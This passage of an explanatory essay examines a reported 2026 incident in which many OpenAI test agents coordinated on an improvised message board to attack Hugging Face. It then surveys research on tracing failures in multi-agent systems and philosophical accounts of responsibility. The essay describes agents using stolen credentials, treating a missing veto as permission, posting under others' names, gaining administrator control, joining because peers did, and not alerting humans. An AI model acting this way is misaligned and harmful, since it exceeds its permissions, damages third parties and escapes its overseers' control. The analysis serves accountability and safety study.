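Agents also treated silence as permission when nobody had proposed anything. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud computing service and noted that there were no HOLDs. As Wijk and colleagues paraphrase its reasoning, nothing on the board prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face, so it could find out what they gave access to. But no agent on the board could give permission to use somebody else's credentials, so the lack of a prohibition there did not amount to permission. The shipping agent in the wholesaler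 example made a similar mistake when it took a missing entry as clearance to ship.

A veto could stop an agent that asked for one. One agent found login details for an email account on a system the others had broken into. It considered using the account to ask a dataset's owner for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. 38148c vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent dropped the idea. Yet 38148c also posted the exposed credentials and found the first way into Hugging Face's servers. What the rules prevented depended on which agent happened to reply and what that agent objected to.

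Other agents ignored the rules. One agent complained that its files had changed despite its HOLD, and it could not tell whether the culprit was careless or malicious.

### Names and signatures

The investigators traced messages and confirmed that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent, but any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names and accidentally posted as another agent, which triggered an unwanted response. Another agent wrote in its reasoning that a message might come from an impostor, since anyone could use any name.

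Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. An agent would publish a key that others could use to check whether later messages came from the holder of the matching secret key. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages among roughly 63,000 text messages.

The signing scheme had no root of trust. In identity schemes that people design, a trusted party usually confirms who holds each key, but on the board an agent claimed a name and a key together. A signature could therefore show that two messages had the same author, but not whom the author was acting for or whether it had the right to give an order. Signatures were also useful only if readers checked them. One agent asked itself whether it should verify a signature, apparently did not, and then reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation.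 Signing began when the attack on Hugging Face was nearly over, so it is unclear whether it would have made a difference earlier.

Sometimes an agent's working environment reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending, so questioning it would not have established who wrote them.

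### Why agents joined, and what a few refused to do

The investigators used analysis agents to examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, in the hour when the most new agents joined. The analysis agents found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought task solutions or records of earlier attempts; an agent could have more than one motive. Only 25 were acting on a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the reasons a model writes down may differ from what caused its behaviour.

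If the figures are roughly right, most of the agents joined without a direct assignment, because they expected to find something useful. Seeing others take part could also be a reason to join. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at how the test was marked. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a *Fortune* article of October 2026. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour. On his reading, whoever designed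 the marking bears some of the responsibility.

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

A few agents held back. One noticed that an account had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to stay out of it. Another found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing so because of the ethical risk, but kept exploring Hugging Face with other credentials it had no right to use. The investigators found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

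A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone. Some raised the alarm on the board instead. One agent saw a private key in a log and posted a call for urgent containment, which went to the same agents that were carrying out the attack.

### What people at OpenAI knew

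OpenAI gave its agents one shared login for the package store to install software. A login record would therefore not have shown which agent did what. In May, agents in training runs started using this login to leave notes for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an early version of the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI removed the shared login and rebuilt the store, which erased the old messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and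 by 8 July agents had a new board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or understand why the communication mattered. Some employees had the crucial fact, but the people best placed to act on it did not, much as at the wholesaler. This is a weak excuse for the company as a whole, because any organisation that runs dangerous tests has an ordinary duty to get warnings to the right person.

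OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It does not explain why the responders' discovery did not reach the leaders. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so this part of the story relies on the company's own account.

Connecting the attack with OpenAI took another week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs after an alert about unusual activity, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that the address of OpenAI's package store appeared in its own evidence. OpenAI announced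 its role on 21 July.

A large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. A week later, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI eventually disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

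OpenAI had also helped to produce the behaviour. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings and using improvised channels, though the company does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself. Although nobody ordered the attack, OpenAI had considerable control over the conditions that led to it.

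Several of OpenAI's reforms concern who must act on a warning. The company says it will specify which teams take part in a response and who may pause or stop a run. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The problem was partly how the incident was classified, since an incident that falls between two specialist teams can easily be handled by neither. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks.

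These reforms may not have been enough. California alleges that on 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim.

### Authority among the agents, responsibility at the company

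Investigators could trace most of the messages, and every agent involved belonged to OpenAI. They could find out who had told an agent to do something, but nobody had been entitled to give those instructions. An agent could point to an assignment, the absence of a veto or a signed go-ahead, but none of these led back to a person who had permitted the attack. The incident is therefore good evidence that authority can become diffused among agents, but much weaker evidence that nobody can be held responsible for what they do.

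It is also hard to say how much the board made the agents less careful, because nobody ran the same agents with the same opportunities but no board. Sharing discoveries clearly made them more capable, and some of their experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone. But on 8 May, four days before the first message on the original board, a lone agent had already tried to get round its restrictions by attacking the package store. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack ran the same model, so many of them may have made the same choice because they had the same tendencies, with little influence on one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and they had done more reasoning, which suggests that persistence mattered as well as the influence of other agents.

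Public authorities have readily identified OpenAI as the party to pursue. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, directing it to keep everything relating to the intrusion. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleging that they had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC News report, the state argues that the danger was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored warning signs. OpenAI may yet defeat these claims, but the state can bring them without showing which of the 700 agents did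 what.

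## Can a failure be traced to one agent afterwards?

An engineer repairing a system of agents needs to know which one went wrong, even where a lawsuit can proceed against a company as a whole. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step that made a joint task fail. A step is one recorded action, such as a message, a tool call or a change to a file.

Tracing a failure to one agent takes more than knowing which agent wrote what. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could match nearly every message they checked to an agent, but that did not tell them whether the attack would still have gone ahead if any one of those agents had been absent.

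### Replacing one step and running the rest again

The usual test is counterfactual. An investigator restores the system to the moment before a step, replaces that step with a better one and lets the agents continue. If the task now succeeds, the original step was decisive.

In the wholesaler example, an investigator could restore Monday night's memory, replace the summariser's "Customer cleared" with "Customer has promised to pay but has not paid", and rerun the shipping agent. If the agent then holds the ovens, the summariser's step was decisive. But the investigator could instead keep the summariser's line and replace the shipping agent's release with a check of the bank account. That would also keep the ovens from being shipped, so both steps count as decisive under this test.

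Who&When is a widely used collection of failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. When correcting any one of several steps alone would have turned a failure into a success, its convention is to count the earliest of them as the decisive step (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*).

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a second attempt may succeed even if nobody has corrected anything. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for this with a placebo. They replace one action and let the same agent continue, five times over. Then they restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and again let it continue five times. Their score, "causal repair", is the difference:

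causal repair = (successes with the new action ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5)

If four of five reruns succeed with the new action and one of five with the original, the score is 60 percentage points.

Without a placebo for comparison, a step can appear to have caused a failure when the rerun merely succeeded by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. Canale and Soulis cite an experiment in which rerunning failed tasks without any guidance repaired 6.9 per cent of them. If every failure had that chance of being repaired on each try, at least one of five tries would succeed about 30 per cent of the time (1 − 0.931⁵), even if the replacements made no difference.

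The rerun must also start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Reruns from identical copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The copies did not record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every rerun matched the original. The test used no language model and the final result never changed, so it is unclear how much these differences matter with real agents.

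Exact replay is not always possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 coding runs replayed exactly, while the rest printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens. A firm that rents its model from another company may be unable to repeat a run exactly.

### When several agents cause the failure together

Even a perfect replay may not trace a failure to one agent. Suppose two of the wholesaler's agents had independently written that the customer had paid. If an investigator corrects only one of the entries, the shipping agent still finds the other and releases the ovens. Neither entry then counts as decisive, although together they caused the loss. When harm requires two errors at once, correcting either one prevents it, so both count as decisive.

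One response is to change steps in combination. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a Shapley estimator, which averages each step's contribution across different combinations of steps. The paper's evidence so far comes from synthetic cases where the right answer was known beforehand.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed failed runs by single agents in a simulated customer service job, looking for an action that put the goal out of reach. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. Usually the agent had stopped or handed the task to a human when it could still have succeeded. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents in larger systems can also arise from interactions among components that all work as designed. An engineer then has to change how the components fit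 together.

### How often do the methods find the right step?

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on general-purpose tasks. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from systems that a program assembled, each with a different design, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Human experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each run, and settled the labels over several rounds.

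Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model find the fault: showing it the whole record at once, going through the record step by step, and repeatedly halving the part that might contain the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, when shown the whole record, named the right agent in 51 to 54 per cent of cases but the right step in only about 13 per cent. Naagarajan and Streif cite Zhang and colleagues' step accuracies as 25.5 per cent on one of the two sets and 8.8 per cent on the other.

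Those scores are out of date. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared many newer systems on Who&When and on TraceElephant, a collection by Chen and colleagues with fuller records. The table gives the best result in each column, so the scores in one row can come from two different systems.

| Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
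| Who&When, program-assembled systems | 68% | 48% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 68% | 29% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |

The samples are small (29 per cent of the hand-built set is 17 runs), but the best step accuracy in other work is also about half or less. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2 per cent of failed runs, and repeated trials with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave between 45 and 50 per cent.

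Errors made early are especially hard to find. In TraceElephant's runs of Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' method identified the faulty step 52 per cent of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8 per cent when it was in the first third. A bad plan, like a bad entry in a shared memory, may do no visible damage until much later.

Tracing methods score much higher on errors that researchers insert on purpose. To build *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures, researchers replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and then inserted one error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the step that caused each failure is known. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps of a run by their words and word fragments. It found the right step for 90.9 per cent of the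 inserted errors in text runs, but for only 27.1 per cent of the naturally occurring failures in TraceElephant.

Part of that gap may be due to training, since Duan and colleagues had 6,257 examples of inserted errors and only 218 natural failures. An inserted error is also easier to trace, because there is exactly one and it changed the outcome, whereas a natural failure may have several causes or no decisive step.

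Labelling conventions can also inflate scores. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer service runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67 to 96 per cent of the time. When an agent gave up, the convention was to label the point where it did so, which is usually near the end. The rule did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm a decisive step.

Canale and Soulis score whether a proposed correction works, instead of using labels. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points for causal repair on 62 failures by single agents, and there were five failures that no model could repair. However, a correction can work without being at the step where things first went wrong. For now, an automatic tracer can help an engineer decide where to look first, but on natural failures it is wrong too often to serve as evidence against anyone.

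### Agreeing on the kind of failure

Some of the difficulty lies in the question itself, because experts also disagree about the answer. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable, since experts may differ on how the agents should have done the task.

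People seem to agree more readily on what kind of failure occurred than on which agent caused it. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that the team developed MAST from 150 runs and that expert annotators agreed at 0.88 on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa or a close relative). The data and measures differ from those of Chen and colleagues, so the comparison is only rough.

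MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. System design issues include sending a task to the wrong agent. Inter-agent misalignment covers conflicting objectives and breakdowns in communication. Task verification failures occur when nobody checks the output properly. The wholesaler's loss could fit all three, since the summariser deleted its sources, the sales agent's note misled the warehouse, and no agent checked for payment.

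However, knowing a failure's category doesn't establish its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that, according to MAST, verification failures are also frequent in runs that succeed. A missing check in a failed run therefore doesn't show that the check would have prevented the failure. The larger MAST collection, of 1,642 runs, also relies on labels from a language model. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which uses a different classification, found models unreliable at this kind of labelling, especially when they had to link a failure to a particular turn in a conversation.

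### What a log must hold

An investigator who sees only what agents wrote has to guess what information they received. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs from TraceElephant's records, accuracy fell from 66 to 56 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and from 30 to 19 per cent for identifying the faulty step. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, because those records contain only outputs.

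Many of an agent's inputs in a shared-memory system are entries it has read, so an adequate log records reads as well as writes. It includes searches that found nothing, since an agent may take a missing entry as permission. It also keeps every version of each entry and lists the entries an agent used to make a derived one. When an agent acts, the log records the rule or permission the agent relied on and who granted it.

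Suppose the wholesaler's summariser had kept the original entries and the log had recorded everything except what the shipping agent read. The graph shows which entries could have led to the release of the ovens. Question marks show the two routes that can't be confirmed or ruled out without a record of what the agent read.

```
A: ship once invoice clears ---+
                               +---> C: customer cleared ---?---> D: ovens released
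B: customer promises to pay ---+

A and B, read directly -------------------------------------?---> D: ovens released
```

If the shipping agent read C, it followed a false summary, and the wholesaler should repair the summariser. If it read A and B, it ignored the credit manager's condition, and the shipping agent itself needs repair. The false summary would still be a hazard, but it did not contribute to this loss. The log is consistent with both explanations.

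The investigator could rerun the decision to help find out, giving the shipping agent only A and B twenty times. If it always holds the ovens, it probably read C on the day. If it often releases them, both explanations remain possible. A log line such as "shipping agent read C, version 1, Tuesday 09:12" would show that the agent had seen C, but not that it relied on it, so the investigator would still want to rerun the decision without C.

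The other fields matter for similar reasons. If the summariser had corrected C at noon on Tuesday, an auditor who saw only the latest version would find an accurate summary and suspect the shipping agent. Without the links from A and B to C, the auditor could not tell whether the summariser had distorted real entries or invented a new one. Without the rule that let the shipping agent release orders for cleared customers, the auditor could not tell whether that agent had exceeded its instructions or followed them. Chen and colleagues' experiment did not test these fields separately, so the support for them comes more from examples like this one than from measurement.

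### Why the decisive step does not settle blame

Choosing the decisive step can already involve a judgement about who should have done what. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later agent, rather than to the one that made the first error, if the later agent had the job of catching such errors and could still have put things right. By this rule, the wholesaler's shipping agent would be responsible if its job had included checking for payment. It did not, so under the rule the summariser is responsible. The only difference between the two cases is a line in the instructions that the warehouse manager was responsible for.

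The usual test also covers only the steps in the run. The wholesaler's managers chose the summariser and set the shipping rule before the first recorded step, so replacing steps one at a time can never trace the failure to them. To test their decisions, an investigator would have to rerun the task with a different design. Cemri and colleagues tried such changes, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp put the gains at 9.4 and 15.6 per cent.

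Hindsight is also a problem, because in the main test by Canale and Soulis, the model that proposes a correction has access to the whole run and its failed outcome. Its correction can show what would have worked, but blame depends on whether the agent or its principal could have known that at the time, which the correction doesn't show.

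## Can a group of agents do harm for which nobody is responsible?

Blame requires both knowledge and control. In a group, one party may have the knowledge and another the control, so everyone may have an excuse for something the group did. Philosophers disagree about whether nobody is responsible in such cases or it is only hard to tell who is.

### Many hands and learning machines

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought both answers distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each official by two criteria. The causal criterion requires that the official's act or omission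 contributed to the outcome, and the volitional criterion requires that the official did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also matched each criterion with the excuses officials use, such as that the decision would have gone through anyway or that nobody had mentioned the risk.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, where she described it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum thought people could reverse the loss of accountability, so she was not claiming that responsibility had vanished. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits her essay for machine learning.

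Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for the wholesaler's $40,000 loss looks fragmented, since the IT manager and the warehouse manager each answer for a different part of it.

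Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for its actions. If he is right, no human meets the conditions for blame, whereas in Thompson's problem some people meet them but are hard to pick out. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

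The maker's responsibility depends largely on how precisely it has to predict the harm. OpenAI had reason to expect more agents to break the rules on internet access, because an internal team had seen agents do so in May, although nobody there could have known that an agent called 38148c would find exposed credentials on 10 July. People regularly blame one another for harm whose details were unpredictable, as when a driver speeds through a village and hits a stranger.

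### How much responsibility does each party have?

When two of the wholesaler's agents had each recorded a false payment, the counterfactual test found neither entry decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this by counting how far each party was from being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party alone. A party that did not contribute to the outcome scores 0. For each of the two false entries, k is 1 because the other entry would have to be removed before the outcome depended on it alone, so each scores 1/2.

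Chockler and Halpern illustrate the measure with elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before a sixth could change the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one of the winner's six voters could have changed it.

| Result | k | Degree for each winning voter | Total for all winning voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6, or about 1.8 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

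The totals do not come to 1, because the measure doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the voters.

In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree of responsibility would be 1/501, so responsibility can become very small without reaching zero. Chockler and Halpern note that engineers can use the same measure to check a system's fault tolerance, since no component of a robust system has a high degree of responsibility. But if designers add spare agents so that the work continues when one fails, they also lower every agent's degree of responsibility for any harm the work causes.

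Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as a party's expected degree of responsibility before it acts. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle is loaded, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame depends on whether one considers what a party knew or what it should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effect has no blame given what she actually believed, but a great deal given what she ought to have checked.

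Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that these numbers are not a complete account of moral responsibility, because their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. Someone who votes for a cruel measure is arguably just as much to blame when it passes 11–0 as when it passes 6–5. So if several hundred agents each get a low score, we can't conclude that their principals did little wrong.

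### Can the group itself be responsible?

If no individual is fully responsible, perhaps the group is. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, and support this with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. For example, an imaginary board of three engineers must decide whether to reopen a bridge. They agree that it should reopen if and only if the deck is sound, the cables are sound and the expected traffic is within limits.

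| Member | Deck sound? | Cables sound? | Traffic within limits? | Reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member wants the bridge to stay closed, but for each condition, a majority believes it is met. If the board votes on the conditions and then follows its own rule, it will reopen a bridge that all three members consider unsafe. List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a group cannot in general keep its views consistent if it takes its view on each question from what its members think about that question. In extreme cases, no member shares the view on which the group acts. Pettit calls the result a "problem of no hands", in which the group is responsible but none of its members is.

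Agents that pool findings in a shared memory could do the same. If three agents each record findings on all three conditions, a fourth that acts on the majority finding for each condition may take a step that the other three would have rejected.

But the engineers may still be to blame. Each of them thought the bridge was unsafe, and any of them could have asked for a final vote. The agents in the example have a better excuse if they finished their work before the fourth agent read it. Even then, whoever designed the procedure could have included a final check.

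List extends the theory of group agency to AI systems and suggests that a group agent is itself a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people instead of electronics. In his account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent what it wants, and the capacity to act on both. He doesn't think joint activity is enough to make a group an agent, since workers on strike act together but their agency remains individual. His practical test is whether observers need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

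Some groups of agents that share a memory could pass this test. In a blackboard system with a control unit that decides which agent acts next and a conflict-resolver that looks for contradictions, the board works somewhat like a set of beliefs and the assigned task like a goal. The message board of July 2026 is a weaker candidate. If the investigators' automated labels are roughly right, most agents joined the attack to further their own tasks, not because they were assigned to it, so the group was more like workers on strike than like a company.

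List holds that an agent must meet three further conditions to deserve blame: it must be able to make moral judgements and respond to them, have access to the information those judgements need, and have control over the choice. A company can meet the moral condition through procedures such as an ethics committee that can stop a project. The July agents had no comparable way to reach a judgement as a group. One agent vetoed an email that would have manipulated a real person, while others continued to use stolen credentials, and neither decision bound the whole group.

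The obvious group agent in that case is OpenAI, with the AI agents as part of its machinery. Philosophers are still debating how to judge such combinations. The University of Oxford's 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

### Does blaming the group let anyone off?

List thinks that members of a responsible group are still responsible for what they do in three roles: carrying out an action knowingly and willingly, authorising it, or designing the organisation that produced it. He applies the same three roles to the operators, owners and makers of AI systems. The group's responsibility is meant to cover whatever these individual responsibilities leave out.

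List's main example, taken from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company's safety procedures very poor, but the courts did not hold anyone as responsible as the disaster seemed to warrant. List suggests that holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap.

List compares an AI system's designer to a parent, who helped shape an adult child but doesn't normally answer for the child's conduct. The comparison is too generous to developers, because parents cannot choose a child's rewards as precisely as OpenAI chose those of its research model, run thousands of copies of the child at once, or stop them all when something goes wrong. List himself rejects the idea that unpredictability alone excuses a maker, and he warns against letting companies escape responsibility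 by saying "the algorithm did it".

He proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply, objects to both parts. It argues that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group closes a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold that group responsible. A contract that makes someone pay for harm doesn't make them deserve blame for it.

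### A claimed proof that accountability can fail

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no method of dividing responsibility among individuals can be adequate.

The paper models people and AI agents as a network in which each link shows that one party influences another. The proof concerns loops containing at least one person and one AI agent. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic model's output goes to a treatment model, a physician reviews the treatment recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model.

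Tibebu and Shemtaga use two measures of an agent's autonomy, each running from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains after learning the supervisor's beliefs. They multiply the two measures for each AI agent in the loop and use the lowest product as the loop's level of autonomy, Λ.

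They then set four requirements, or axioms, for dividing responsibility:

- **Attributability:** a party can have a share only if its action made a difference to the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given what that party knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share must reach a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** for every type of outcome, the shares must add up to exactly 1.

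The argument takes only a few steps. Some outcomes depend solely on the parties in the loop, so attributability excludes everyone else. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no party in the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability axiom, no share can exceed that figure either. In a loop of n parties, the shares therefore total at most n × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

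Λ > 1 − 1/n

This threshold, called the "accountability horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two parties, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If a network has several such loops, the threshold for the smallest one applies.

None of the three example systems crosses the threshold. The hospital's level of autonomy is 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667, a group of trading agents reaches 0.621, and a system that helps officials draft policy has no loop. The shares fall short only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.70, which limits the total to 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 and leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. They acknowledge that their calculations on 3,000 randomly generated networks, which agree with the formulas, test the model's internal consistency and not whether it describes real systems. They leave agents that communicate through shared databases for a future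 extension of the model.

### Does the proof depend on how responsibility is divided?

The foreseeability and completeness axioms conflict even when no AI is involved. Suppose one person knowingly takes a 5 per cent risk of injuring somebody, and the injury happens. The foreseeability axiom limits her share of the responsibility to 5 per cent. Nobody else took part, so the other 95 per cent is unassigned. Most people would say she is fully responsible for the injury.

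The conflict is quite general and arises even when the agents have no autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga divide everything that could happen into types of outcome, so each party's probabilities must add up to 1 across all the types. For three parties, the combined total is 3. If there are four types of outcome, at least one has a combined probability of 0.75 or less, so its shares cannot add up to 1.

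The claim that an adequate division always exists below the threshold therefore fails as well. Its proof assumes that the parties' probabilities for an outcome add up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga justify this assumption with a legal test under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. But the test only identifies causes and doesn't assign them shares that could be added up. In an 11–0 vote, for example, every vote counts as a cause because it belongs to a set of six that would have been enough to win.

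The limit on foresight also has a problem. If the agents were fully autonomous (Λ = 1), the limit would be zero, meaning that no party could foresee the outcome. Yet a manager who can't predict a single trade may know that nine out of ten similar systems have lost money, and so expect a loss with a probability of 90 per cent. One of the inequalities in the appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the limit used in the theorem omits it. As with Matthias's argument, the difficulty is that someone who can't predict each action may still be able to foresee the kind of harm.

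Completeness also fixes the total amount of responsibility, so one party's share reduces what is left for the others. Chockler and Halpern's measure has no fixed total, and it gives each of the six majority voters in a 6–5 vote a degree of responsibility of 1. The legal rule of joint and several liability has no fixed total either. Each of several wrongdoers can owe the victim the full amount, so two wrongdoers would have shares of 1 each, for a total of 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule as a precedent for sharing accountability, but it violates their own completeness axiom.

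Strict liability avoids the theorem in a different way. It requires an operator to pay for harm even if the operator was not at fault and could not have foreseen the harm. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns only divisions that satisfy all four axioms. But a society can use strict liability to make sure somebody answers for every outcome, although having to pay doesn't establish that anybody deserves blame.

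Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that assigning responsibility to coalitions could restore a full allocation. They also find that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs a causal connection to the outcome, which they think some relational traditions in ethics would allow.

They maintain that audits and transparency cannot help at a fixed level of autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because an agent has less epistemic autonomy when its supervisor can see its beliefs, so its level of autonomy has not stayed fixed. So even by their definition, a record that people can read while the agents work might bring a system back below the threshold.

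Even if these objections hold, a rule that limits each party's responsibility to what that party could foresee on its own may leave much of the responsibility for a joint harm unassigned. That is a reason to change the rule, for committees as well as for AI agents.

### Are gaps rare, or do designers create them?

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply to both Thompson and Pettit that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick". One might agree, because responsibility seems to be missing in the bridge example only if we consider the votes and ignore the members' other options, such as objecting to the result or changing the procedure.

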